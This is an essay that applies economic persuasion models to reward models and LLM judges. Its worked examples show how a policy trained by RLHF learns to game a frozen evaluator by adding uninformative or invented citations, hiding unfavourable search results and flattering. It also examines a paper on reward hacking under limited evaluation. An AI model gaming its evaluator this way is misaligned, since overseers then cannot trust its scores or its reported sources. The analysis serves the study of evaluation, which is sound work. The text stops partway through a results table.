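# Learned Reward Models and AI Judges as Receivers of Persuasive Justifications

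## Persuasion models and the two kinds of machine evaluator

Reward models and LLM judges are programs that score the output of language models. A reward model is a neural network trained on comparisons between answers to output a single number for how good an answer is. An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to grade an answer, compare two answers, or check an answer against a list of criteria. Developers use both in training and testing because people could not read and grade all the text involved.

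That text usually gives a justification along with the answer, which may be a chain of reasoning, a citation, a credential or simply a statement that the author has checked the result. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what happens when a party that knows more offers such support to a party that has to act on it. The receiver in their standard models is a rational agent who understands why the other party is offering it. These models provide a benchmark for machine evaluators by showing how much a perfectly sceptical reader could learn from a justification, and what that reader would need to know about its author to do so.

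### A running case

A user asks a language model how much to reduce a drug's dose for a patient with weak kidneys. The model replies that the dose should be halved, and adds that it has checked this figure against a published guideline. An evaluator must accept or reject the reply without an answer key, access to the guideline, or the medical knowledge to work out the dose.

In the theory's terms, the model is the sender and the evaluator is the receiver. The prior is the probability the receiver assigns to the answer being right before it considers the message, and the posterior is the probability it assigns afterwards. Here the prior is 0.3, on the assumption that 30 percent of answers to such questions are right. The receiver earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a mistaken one, so it accepts once the posterior reaches one half. The sender earns 1 for acceptance, whether the answer is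 right or wrong. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the same numbers in its example of a prosecutor and a judge.

Bayes' rule links prior and posterior. For a message m,

P(right | m) = 0.3 × P(m | right) / [0.3 × P(m | right) + 0.7 × P(m | wrong)].

If nine in ten right answers and nine in ten wrong ones come with the words "I have checked", the words carry no information and the posterior stays at 0.3. If only three in ten wrong answers include them, the posterior rises to 0.56 and the receiver accepts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) notes in a footnote that a signal gets its meaning only from how the sender uses it. The three standard models differ in what, if anything, prevents the two rates from being equal.

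### Cheap talk

A message is cheap talk if sending it does not itself make the sender better or worse off and the receiver cannot verify it. "I have checked the guideline" is an example. If the evaluator accepted replies containing this sentence more often, senders with wrong answers would gain by writing it too, until right and wrong answers contained it equally often. The posterior would then fall back to 0.3, and the evaluator would reject every reply, including the 30 percent that are right. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, that every cheap talk game has one, and that no equilibrium is better when the sender always prefers the same one of two actions, as in the running case.

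Cheap talk can still inform when the two sides' interests partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the sender then reports, in effect, only a range in which the truth lies, and that closer interests allow a more informative report. In the textbook version, suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the receiver gives a mark equal to the quality it expects, and the sender wants a mark 0.1 above the deserved one (a bias of 0.1). If the receiver trusted exact reports, every sender would exaggerate a little, so exact reports cannot be an equilibrium. An equilibrium with two messages is possible, where "below 0.3" earns a mark of 0.15 and "above 0.3" earns 0.65. A sender whose quality is exactly 0.3 would like a mark of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no sender gains by switching messages. Three messages are already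 too many for a bias of this size, and at a bias of 0.25 or more the messages convey no information.

More dimensions also help. In an example from Wolitzky's slides, a seller has two goods and profits equally from selling either, so he has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds.

This analysis relies on strong assumptions about the receiver. The receiver knows the prior and the sender's payoffs, and it correctly anticipates how a sender with those payoffs will write, although it never observes the sender's rule directly. It also cannot commit in advance to a fixed way of turning messages into verdicts.

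### Verifiable disclosure

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) describes cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end, the sender can withhold facts but cannot fake them.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the consequence with boxes of apples. A box holds between zero and 100 apples, the seller knows how many, and any label must be true. If the seller labels a box "at least six", the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The buyer also concludes that a box without a label is empty. Because the buyer always assumes the worst quality consistent with the label, the seller does best to disclose everything. This is called the unraveling result, because the sellers with the best boxes reveal their quality, those with the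 next best then do the same to avoid being mistaken for worse, and so on down to the worst.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and may report or conceal each one. He calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He also considers a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of data. The salesman then shows as many of the most favourable data as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer presumes that the rest are no better than the least favourable one shown.

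In a variant of the running case, the model has a search tool whose log it cannot alter, and the evaluator can read any page of the log that the model attaches. If the log contains proof whenever the answer is right, the model attaches that proof when it has a right answer, and the evaluator rejects any reply with no proof attached. The evaluator then accepts 30 percent of replies and makes no mistakes.

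These models again make strong assumptions about what the receiver knows, though more about the sender's evidence than about the sender's character. Grossman's buyers know that the seller knows the number of apples. Milgrom's buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding information, as though the buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". If the receiver is unsure whether the sender has any evidence, the sender's silence may just mean that he has none, and the unraveling stops.

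Full disclosure can also fail because the receiver has too few actions. In the simplest variant of an example in *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026), a buyer can only say yes or no. Quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer says yes if she expects it to be at least 0.75 on average. Under full disclosure, the seller makes the sale a quarter of the time. If he instead proves only that quality is at least 0.5, the average quality given that proof is exactly 0.75, so the buyer says yes and he makes the sale half the time. A seller with quality 0.9 has no reason to reveal more, since he already makes the sale. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium, and the best one for the buyer, but it is not the only one. An evaluator that only accepts or rejects therefore gives a sender less reason to reveal everything than one that assigns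 finely graded marks.

### Bayesian persuasion

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender chooses a rule for producing information before anyone sees the result, and cannot distort or hide that result. The receiver observes both the rule and the result. In their example, a prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

In the running case, the sender commits to a checking procedure that returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed". The sender's best procedure confirms every right answer and three sevenths of the wrong ones. It therefore confirms 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 percent of answers, and half of those are right. The posterior for a confirmed answer is exactly at the threshold of one half, and the receiver accepts because the model assumes it breaks ties in the sender's favour. It accepts 60 percent of replies even though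 it knows that only 30 percent are right and that the sender designed the procedure to produce this outcome. Its verdicts are correct 70 percent of the time, the same rate as if it had rejected every reply unread.

Bayes' rule requires only that the posteriors average to the prior, here 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The sender can choose any distribution of posteriors that meets this constraint, so it puts as much probability as possible on a posterior just high enough to secure acceptance. For any prior μ below one half, the highest acceptance rate is 2μ. A procedure that confirmed everything would achieve nothing, as Dughmi and Xu note of a prosecutor who always claims guilt, because the receiver would fall back on the prior.

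A receiver who fully knows the rule can therefore still be persuaded. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a review of the later literature, gives the example of a school that improves its students' job prospects by issuing only coarse grades, even though employers understand how the grades are produced. Knowing the rule does limit how much the receiver can be persuaded. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more than commitment does, so the receiver in the running case accepts at most 60 percent of answers. An evaluator that accepts more than that, on questions where 30 percent of answers are right, is not updating as a Bayesian with the correct prior and these payoffs would.

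Commitment is a demanding assumption, but it is realistic in some settings. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of clinical trials, whose design researchers must register before they enrol the first patient.

### How a reward model works

A trained evaluator breaks several of these assumptions, and the way it is built shows which ones. Developers start with a set of questions and have a language model write two or more answers to each. Human raters compare the answers in pairs and choose the better one. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer, which would normally predict the next word, is replaced by one that outputs a single number. It takes in the question and the whole answer and returns a score r.

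A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons connects the scores to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 0.73, a two-point lead to 0.88 and a three-point lead to 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The gradient with respect to the score difference is largest for pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order. When the rejected answer scores two points above the chosen one, this gradient is about seven times as large as when the chosen answer leads by two points.

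Only differences between scores affect the probabilities. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes none of them, so the scale has no natural zero, and anyone who wants a verdict of accept or reject has to pick a threshold. The formula gives the probability that a human rater will choose one reply over another. Suppose that a rater in the running case prefers "halve the dose, as the guideline recommends" to a bare "reduce it by a quarter". The label covers the entire reply, so it does not show whether the dose or the mention of the guideline swayed the rater. If the first reply later scores one point higher than the second, that means a rater would choose it in about 73 cases out of 100, not that halving the dose is right with probability 0.73.

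The main use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model in training, called the policy, writes answers to a stream of questions. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the policy departs from the model it started as, so the quantity to maximise is the average of

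r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where x is the question, y the answer, π the policy, π₀ the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. In the simplest arrangement the reward model stays frozen throughout. Developers also use reward models outside training, for instance to pick the best of several candidate answers.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human raters. It compares answers, often according to written principles, and developers either train a reward model on its choices or use its scores directly as the policy's reward.

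### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge needs no separate training on comparisons. It judges by its prompt, which sets out the task, the criteria and the form of the verdict. To make a judge stricter about unsupported medical claims, developers add a sentence to the prompt, whereas for a reward model they would have to collect new comparisons and train it again. How the judge applies that sentence still depends on what it learned in its general training.

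Depending on its prompt, a judge may score a single answer, say from 1 to 10, or pick the better of two. The prompt may also contain a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. For the dosage question, a rubric might award four points for the correct reduction, two for naming a guideline and two for advising the patient to consult a doctor. The judge decides on each criterion and a program adds up the points. Rubrics make the standard explicit, but a judge can't check some criteria from the reply alone. It can check that the reply names a guideline, but to check whether the guideline contains the stated dose, it needs a search tool or the correct figure in the prompt.

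Many AI judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. This lets them redo a calculation or weigh one criterion against another, and it leaves a record that people can inspect. A standard reward model produces its score in a single pass, without written reasoning. Some evaluators fall between the two kinds because developers train language models specifically to reason about an answer and then score it.

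Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. When the answers are essays, advice or summaries, a program can't check them against an answer key, so LLM judges do much of the grading. LLM judges also grade answers in deployed products and provide rewards during training.

### Why the justification reaches the evaluator

When a mathematics problem has a known result or a program has a set of tests, software can check the answer and ignore the justification. The dosage question has no such check, and the evaluator normally receives the answer and explanation together as one piece of text. Users read the explanation too, so developers want it to be good and score it along with the answer. Written reasoning also helps an evaluator find mistakes, because an error in a unit conversion is easier to spot in the conversion itself than in the final dose.

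A single reply can therefore mix the kinds of message that the theory treats separately. A worked calculation comes close to verifiable disclosure, because the evaluator can repeat each step. The statement "I have checked this" is cheap talk. A citation may be either, depending on whether the evaluator can open the source.

In training, the policy writes both the answer and its justification, and the reward applies to both. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, set up this situation deliberately, with language models as both sender and receiver. The sender is given a claim and writes a message in its favour, and the receiver then picks a stance from a short list. The sender's reward is the payoff from that stance minus the payoff it could have expected without any message. Reinforcement learning updates only the sender, and the receiver's parameters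 stay fixed. In ordinary RLHF nobody asks the policy to persuade, but the update works the same way. If a sentence in the justification raises the score, the policy becomes more likely to write such sentences again, whether or not they improve the answer.

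## What changes in the theory when the receiver is a trained function

The receiver in the economic models works out its response to each message from what it knows about the sender. A frozen evaluator applies a rule it learned from answers by an earlier version of the policy. That rule may suit those answers perfectly and still fail badly once the policy adapts to it.

Suppose that 40 percent of a policy's answers are correct, and that the policy cites a source in 60 percent of its correct answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones. An evaluator learns these proportions exactly from its training data, and it accepts an answer when the posterior probability that the answer is correct is at least one half. Out of 100 answers, the four combinations occur this often:

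| | Correct | Wrong | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a citation | 24 | 12 | 2/3 |
| Without a citation | 16 | 48 | 1/4 |

The evaluator accepts the 36 answers with a citation and rejects the other 64. It judges 72 answers correctly, compared with 60 if it had rejected everything.

Developers now train the policy against this evaluator, and the policy learns to cite a source in every answer. If nothing else changes, 40 of every 100 answers are still correct. The evaluator still accepts any answer with a citation, so it accepts all 100, including the 60 that are wrong. It would now make fewer errors, 40 instead of 60, by rejecting every answer without reading it.

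A Bayesian receiver who knew that the policy now cites a source in every answer would learn nothing from the citations, so its posterior would stay at 0.4 and it would reject every answer. To persuade this receiver, the policy would have to keep its citations informative, and its best plan would be to commit to citing a source in all 40 correct answers and in 40 of the 60 wrong ones. Half of the cited answers would then be correct, and the receiver would accept 80 out of 100. This is Kamenica and Gentzkow's limit of twice the prior. The frozen evaluator exceeds it by accepting all 100. How strongly real evaluators respond to citations is an empirical question, but the mechanism needs only a feature that went with correctness in the training data and that the policy can add without penalty.

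### Who moves first

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a rule and the receiver responds to it. With a frozen evaluator, the order is reversed. Its scoring rule is fixed before the policy's first update, and the policy adapts to it.

Moving first need not put the evaluator at a disadvantage, because its developer can anticipate the policy's response. Suppose the developer expects the policy to add citations freely. If the evaluator accepted either kind of message, with or without citations, the policy would send that kind every time, and the evaluator would accept everything and be right 40 percent of the time. The best available rule is therefore to ignore citations and reject everything, which is right 60 percent of the time. The evaluator in the example fails because its training found the best rule for the old policy without accounting for how the policy would respond.

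Research on this problem is called strategic classification. In a typical case, a bank lends based on credit scores, and applicants open extra credit cards to raise theirs. Most of this work assumes that the decision-maker leads and the applicants follow. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the order depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers write emails that get past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and the spammers adapt once a week, they have to consider how the filter will respond to their new emails, so in effect the spammers lead. The proof requires a large enough difference in speed and spammers who learn reasonably well from experience. For logistic regression, a standard type of classifier, Zrnic and colleagues also find that both sides do better when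 the classifier follows. That result assumes that manipulation changes an item's appearance but not its true label, as when someone adds a citation to an answer that gives the wrong dose.

A frozen reward model is the leader by this measure. It would still be the leader if it were retrained between runs, as long as the policy adapted faster.

Strategic classification usually assumes that manipulation has a cost. In RLHF, that cost is the penalty for departing from the starting model. Suppose acceptance earns a reward of 1 and the policy can only choose whether to add a citation to each existing answer. The best policy under the penalty then multiplies the starting model's odds of citing by e^(1/β). With β = 0.5 this factor is about 7.4, which raises the citation rate from 60 to 92 percent for correct answers and from 20 to 65 percent for wrong ones. The evaluator accepts 76 percent of answers,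 and just over half of those are wrong. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000 and practically every answer carries a citation, so a penalty this weak offers almost no protection. A strong penalty limits the added citations but also holds back real improvements.

### What the evaluator knows about the sender

*Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) lists what a receiver needs in order to respond perfectly: an accurate prior, knowledge of the sender's rule, updating by Bayes' rule, and knowledge of its own payoffs. A reward model has none of these separately. Training merges them into one score, which reflects how often answers in the training comparisons were good and how often the good ones had citations.

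The evaluator receives one question and one answer at a time, so its input doesn't show that the policy has changed, even if each of the last thousand answers had a citation. A person reading the same thousand answers probably would notice the citations, and could tell from the overall citation rate and the prior, without checking any answers, that the evaluator's rule has stopped working. If 40 percent of answers are correct and more than 80 percent have a citation, fewer than half of the cited answers can be correct.

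An LLM judge lacks the same information if it starts every judgement from a fresh prompt, but developers can add that information to the prompt. For instance, they can tell the judge that nearly all answers now cite a source, or that the author earns a reward for approval. A judge's general training also covers plenty of text about salesmen, advertisers and their motives, and the judge can reason about these before it gives a score, while a standard reward model cannot.

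It is less clear whether a judge would use this knowledge. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models allow for the incentives of the people who inform them. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as showing that models do this well in controlled settings but start to fail with realistic material such as online advertising.

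Robinson and colleagues' experiments suggest a reason. They gave six recent models practical tasks, such as choosing the one safe repair among four proposed changes to a program, while another model offered advice. When the adviser had instructions to mislead, the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 41 percentage points, from about 71 percent. Yet the models could recognise the bad advice. When asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, they gave an average of −0.47 for harmful advice and 0.54 for helpful advice.

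A warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 points on average, but less than 1 point in the programming task. It also lowered results by 16 points when the advice was good. These experiments covered only 24 tasks, and choosing an action differs from scoring a justification. Still, they separate having the information needed to discount a message from acting on it, which the theory treats as a single ability.

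### Missing evidence

Verifiable disclosure works only if the receiver is suspicious of what the sender leaves out. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists naive receivers among the known obstacles to unraveling.

A fixed scorer is naive in this sense unless it was trained or prompted not to be. Suppose the policy searches for guidance on the kidney patient's dose, finds two documents that recommend halving the dose and one that advises against the drug altogether, and attaches only the first two. A reward model will mark this reply down only if it learned from comparisons in which raters penalised similar omissions, which they could do only if they had seen the full search results. Developers can instruct an LLM judge to reject any reply that does not attach the complete search log, which works as long as the judge can tell whether the log is complete.

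A simple example shows where unraveling stops when the evaluator is frozen. Suppose answer quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the policy can either prove an answer's quality or stay silent. The evaluator gives a proven answer a score equal to its quality and an unproven answer 0.5, because silence was unrelated to quality in its training data. The policy therefore proves quality only when it is above 0.5. The unproven answers then have an average quality of 0.25, but the evaluator still gives them 0.5.

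If the developers retrain the evaluator on the true quality of the silent answers, its mark for silence drops to 0.25, and the policy starts to prove quality between 0.25 and 0.5 as well. The next retraining lowers the mark to 0.125, and after five rounds it is below 0.02. Grossman's buyers reason through the whole chain before they see any boxes, but a trained function needs new data for every step.

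Penalising all silence is a crude substitute. In the citation example, 16 of the 40 correct answers have no citation, perhaps because no suitable source exists, and the evaluator already rejects all of them. A heavier penalty would also push the policy to cite sources whether or not it had any. If the evaluator cannot open the sources, the policy can satisfy it with invented ones, which makes the messages cheap talk again.

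### Small errors and large ones

No trained evaluator responds perfectly, and the theory appears very sensitive to mistakes. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) describes a seller whose apples are good with probability 1/3. His signals leave the buyer only just willing to buy, so if she believes the probability is 0.32 instead of 1/3, she never buys. Similarly, an evaluator with a prior of 0.39 would reject every answer under the 80 percent plan in the citation example.

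The sender can protect itself by leaving a margin, and it loses little by doing so. If it cites sources in slightly fewer wrong answers, the posterior rises above one half, and a receiver with a slightly wrong prior still accepts. Chen and Lin prove that this works in general if each of the receiver's actions is the only best one in some state of the world. An evaluator that should accept right answers and reject wrong ones meets this condition. Chen and Lin also prove that the sender cannot gain much more from a receiver who makes small mistakes than from a perfect one.

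For an evaluator with only two verdicts, the limit is easy to derive. Let a be the share of all answers that are correct and accepted, and b the share that are wrong and accepted. Compared with rejecting everything, the evaluator gains a and loses b. Suppose that it does worse than rejecting everything by at most δ, so that b − a ≤ δ. Because a cannot exceed the prior μ,

acceptance rate = a + b = 2a + (b − a) ≤ 2μ + δ.

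With a prior of 0.4, an evaluator whose accuracy is two percentage points below the best possible (δ = 0.02) accepts at most 82 percent of answers. After the policy is trained, the frozen evaluator is right 40 percent of the time when it could be right 60 percent of the time, so δ is 0.2. The limit is then 100 percent, and the evaluator does accept every answer. Results about approximately correct receivers are reassuring when an evaluator is slightly off, but this one still responds to the policy as it was before training, and its error is too large for the limit to rule anything out.

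### Repetition and retraining

The standard models describe a single encounter, but in training the policy meets the same evaluator many times, which helps it find small weaknesses. Suppose that some phrase raises acceptance from 36 to 38 percent. Someone who writes a dozen answers could not detect this. Detecting it at two standard errors takes about 4,700 answers with the phrase and as many without it. Reinforcement learning updates average over many answers, so they pick up small, consistent advantages without an explicit test. If the evaluator is frozen, its response to the phrase also does not change with repetition.

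Suppose the developers now retrain the evaluator as answers arrive, one per round. It accepts cited answers as long as at least half of those it has seen so far were correct, and it rejects answers without citations. For the first T rounds, the policy cites a source only in its correct answers, and the evaluator accepts all 0.4T of them. The policy then starts citing a source in every answer. After s more rounds, the evaluator has seen 0.4T + 0.4s correct cited answers and 0.6s wrong ones. At least half of these are correct until s exceeds 2T, so the evaluator accepts every answer until then.

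After T rounds of honest citation, the evaluator therefore accepts every answer for the next 2T rounds. Over all 3T rounds it accepts 0.4T + 2T = 2.4T answers, or 80 percent, again the classic bound. Half of the accepted answers are correct, the same share as when the sender commits to the best rule from the start. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each answer separately, which gives the policy no reason to cite honestly now to win more acceptances later, so the example shows what a far-sighted sender could achieve.

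The result depends entirely on the evaluator learning which answers were correct. If nobody ever checks the doses, the record never gets worse, and the evaluator keeps accepting everything. If the checks arrive T rounds late, the evaluator accepts everything for 3T rounds instead of 2T, and the average over the whole cycle is 85 percent.

Biased labels do more lasting damage. Suppose that 40 of 100 cited answers are correct, and that labelers mistake one in six of the 60 wrong ones for correct because of the citation. They then mark 50 answers as correct, and training never teaches the evaluator to stop accepting cited answers. Raters who like citations will likewise pass that preference on to a reward model in every new batch of comparisons. Retraining helps only if the new labels come from a source that citations do not influence.

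*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) extends Chen and Lin's earlier analysis of learning receivers into a general theory. In each round, the receiver first uses past experience to choose how it will respond to each possible message. The sender then chooses its rule for that round, with no prior commitment. Whether the sender can exploit this depends on the receiver's regret, meaning how much better the receiver could have done in hindsight. In the table, U* is the most the sender could get by committing to a rule against a perfect receiver.

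| Type of learner | Property | Sender's average payoff after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | No fixed response to each message would have done noticeably better | Can always get close to U* or more |
| No-swap-regret | Replacing one action by another, wherever the learner took it after a given message, would not have helped noticeably either | Close to U*, and not noticeably more |
| Mean-based | Nearly always takes an action with about the best total record so far for the message | In some games well above U* |

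Let Reg(T) be the learner's total regret over T rounds and SReg(T) its total swap regret. Against a no-regret learner, the sender can secure at least U* minus a term of order √(Reg(T)/T) using a single fixed rule. Against a no-swap-regret learner, the sender gets at most U* plus a term of order SReg(T)/T, even if it knows the learning algorithm and changes its rule from round to round.

The square root makes the sender's possible loss much larger than its possible gain. One of Lin and Chen's examples has the same structure as an evaluator that accepts or rejects, so their formula applies to the citation case. If the learner's average regret is 0.01, the sender can be sure of only about 63 percent acceptance, because the learner may make its mistakes by rejecting cited answers. The inequality above limits acceptance to at most 81 percent.

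Many common algorithms are mean-based and have low regret, but not low swap regret. Lin and Chen show how a sender can exploit them in a game with two equally likely states, A and B, and three actions, L, M and R. The receiver gets 1 for M in state B, a tiny positive amount for L in state A, −1 for M in A or L in B, and 0 for R in either state. The sender gets 2 if the receiver plays R in state B and loses 2 if the receiver plays R in state A.

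For the first half of the game, the sender reports A with message 1 and B with message 2, and the receiver learns to answer with L and M respectively. The sender then swaps the messages, so message 1 means B and message 2 means A. After message 1, L's tiny gains from the first half soon disappear. M still has a poor record for that message, so the receiver settles on R and the sender gets 2 each time. After message 2, the receiver continues to play M, whose good record lasts almost to the end. The sender averages about one half per round, although U* is zero. The paper's payoff table also has the sender losing 2 when the receiver plays M in state A, which would cancel this gain, but the paper's calculation uses 0. With 0, U* is still zero and the theorem holds.

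This kind of exploitation works only when the evaluator has more than two actions. Ordinary low regret is enough to protect an evaluator that only accepts or rejects, because the inequality for small errors compares it with one fixed response, rejecting everything. If its average regret goes to zero, its acceptance rate cannot stay above twice the prior. An evaluator that gives marks from 1 to 10 does not have this protection, because it has ten actions.

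Lin and Chen's cap also requires that the receiver has feedback good enough to achieve low swap regret, that it has no private information, and that the probabilities of the states stay the same. A judge with a hidden answer key has private information, and the state probabilities shift if training changes how often the policy is right. Within these models, a sender can exceed the classic bound if the evaluator is frozen, if its labels are missing or biased, or if it has more than two possible verdicts and learns in a way that leaves swap regret.

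### Evaluation that covers only part of quality

In the citation example, the policy changes only the presentation of its answers. Training can also affect how much work goes into the content. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim to prove that any optimised AI system will neglect the aspects of quality that its evaluation does not cover. They build on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

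Wang and Huang start from four axioms that they consider undeniable. Quality has several dimensions, evaluation captures fewer dimensions than there are, the policy responds to the evaluation, and its resources are limited. They then add an assumption about behaviour. If dimension i has true importance wᵢ and the evaluation rewards it with weight rᵢ, the policy acts as if its importance were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the evaluation covers, and
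(1 − λ)wᵢ for one that it does not.

Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the policy's behaviour, as opposed to goals the policy has already acquired from its developers. Each dimension improves with effort, with diminishing returns.

For example, an answer might be judged on two dimensions, the correctness of the dose with importance 0.8 and the quality of the citations with importance 0.2. If the evaluation rewards only citations, with weight 1, and λ is one half, the policy acts as if correctness had importance 0.4 and citations 0.6. If quality is the square root of effort, the ideal division puts 94 percent of the effort into correctness. The policy puts in 31 percent, which leaves total quality 26 percent below the best possible. The general proof follows the same reasoning. The dimensions the evaluation doesn't cover always have the lowest weight relative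 to their true importance, so effort moves away from them.

The proof is sound given those weights, but the weights do not follow from the axioms. Using them means assuming that the evaluation rewards some dimensions separately and the others not at all. An evaluator that outputs only the true total value of the answer condenses many dimensions into one number, so it satisfies the axiom about limited evaluation. Yet a policy that maximises this number divides its effort ideally.

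Wang and Huang anticipate an objection of this kind and reply that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities and leaves the others free. That is true, but it does no harm if the score's direction is that of true value, because movement in the other directions then makes the answer neither better nor worse. The harm depends on whether the score weighs the qualities correctly, which the number of outputs does not determine. Real reward models surely get the weights wrong, but this is an empirical fact about them and not a consequence of finite evaluation.

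Another proposition concerns systems that use tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that affect quality, so the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions it covers goes to zero. Wang and Huang conclude that the distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a given level of coverage. This assumes that distortion always rises as coverage falls, which they have not proved and which is false in general, because with no coverage at all, every dimension keeps the same fraction of its true weight and the policy divides its effort ideally.

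The loss also shrinks gradually as the evaluation covers a smaller share of the dimensions. Suppose all dimensions are equally important, the evaluation rewards five of them with weight 1, λ is still one half, and quality is still the square root of effort. The policy then loses 5.1 percent of the best possible quality with 10 dimensions, 2.1 percent with 100, and 0.25 percent with 1,000, because the five rewarded dimensions take up a smaller share of the effort. As coverage shrinks, the distortion grows only if the rewards on the covered dimensions also grow.

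The model is more useful for predicting which way a policy will drift. Wang and Huang define a distortion index for each feature as the weight the policy acts on divided by the feature's true importance. In the dosage example, the index is 0.5 for correctness and 3 for citations, so the policy will put too much effort into citations. They apply the same logic to excessive length and to flattery, which a reward model overrates if its human raters did. Computing the index requires knowing how the score changes when only one feature changes. Wang and Huang propose calculating this from the reward model's gradients if its parameters are available. If the model gives only scores, a researcher can change a single feature of an answer, such as the citation, and score it again.

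## Whether language models weigh evidence as the theory assumes

In the economic models, the receiver changes its belief by exactly as much as the evidence justifies. A real evaluator can react by the wrong amount to real evidence, or react to text that carries no evidence. To exploit the first error, a sender needs some evidence, even if it is only a weak piece that the evaluator overrates, but it can exploit the second in every answer by adding the right words.

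### Weight of evidence

The weight of evidence of a message is the change it produces in the log-odds of a belief:

w = logit(p after) − logit(p before), where logit(p) = log [p / (1 − p)].

Researchers often measure weight of evidence in decibans (dB), a unit that I. J. Good and Alan Turing introduced. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, three roughly double them, and one raises them by about a quarter.

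In the dosage case, the words "I have checked" were three times as common in right answers as in wrong ones, so they raised the receiver's belief from 0.3 to 0.56. The odds tripled, from 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 to 1.29, which gives a weight of 10 × log₁₀ 3 = 4.8 dB. The same weight would raise a prior of 0.6 to 0.82. For a Bayesian, the weight depends only on how much more often the words come with right answers than with wrong ones, so it can be used to compare evaluators that start from different beliefs.

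If right and wrong answers contain the words equally often, the weight is zero. The frozen evaluator in the citation example learned a weight of 4.8 dB for citations and kept applying it after the true weight had fallen to zero.

### Whether stated probabilities behave like beliefs

These calculations assume that the number a model gives is a belief. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence as a precondition for this. A model that gives a 0.6 probability that a dose is right and a 0.6 probability that it is wrong has no belief to compare with a Bayesian's. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) examines a related requirement, that a model's belief should not drift in a predictable direction as it generates further answers. A model that meets both requirements can still be wrong about the world.

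*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones update more consistently with Bayes' rule. These models had only been pre-trained, unlike the instruction-trained models that serve as judges. The measure, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, also doesn't show whether updates are the right size. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which applies it to games such as a form of poker, computes it by correlating the log-odds changes that Bayes' rule predicts with the ones the model makes, so a model whose updates were all three times too large would get a perfect score.

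### The size of updates on real evidence

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) compares the size of models' updates with real outcomes. It uses published results from three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Each question states a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain cell line. The model reads up to 16 short summaries of related experiments and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. It does not see the experiment that directly tests the hypothesis, which provides the correct answer. Half of the hypotheses are true.

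The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model. They also trained three versions of Qwen3, called Ibis0, on 96,000 such questions. They trained two of these by reinforcement learning, with a reward for accurate probabilities. Both state a probability in text, one after written reasoning. The third is a classifier whose final layer outputs a single number. It is built like a reward model but learned from true outcomes rather than raters' choices.

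The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen true hypothesis gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one.

| Model | Brier score | Ranking score | Slope β | Error on conflicting evidence (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.50 | – | – |
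| Qwen3, no written reasoning | 0.334 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 7.54 |
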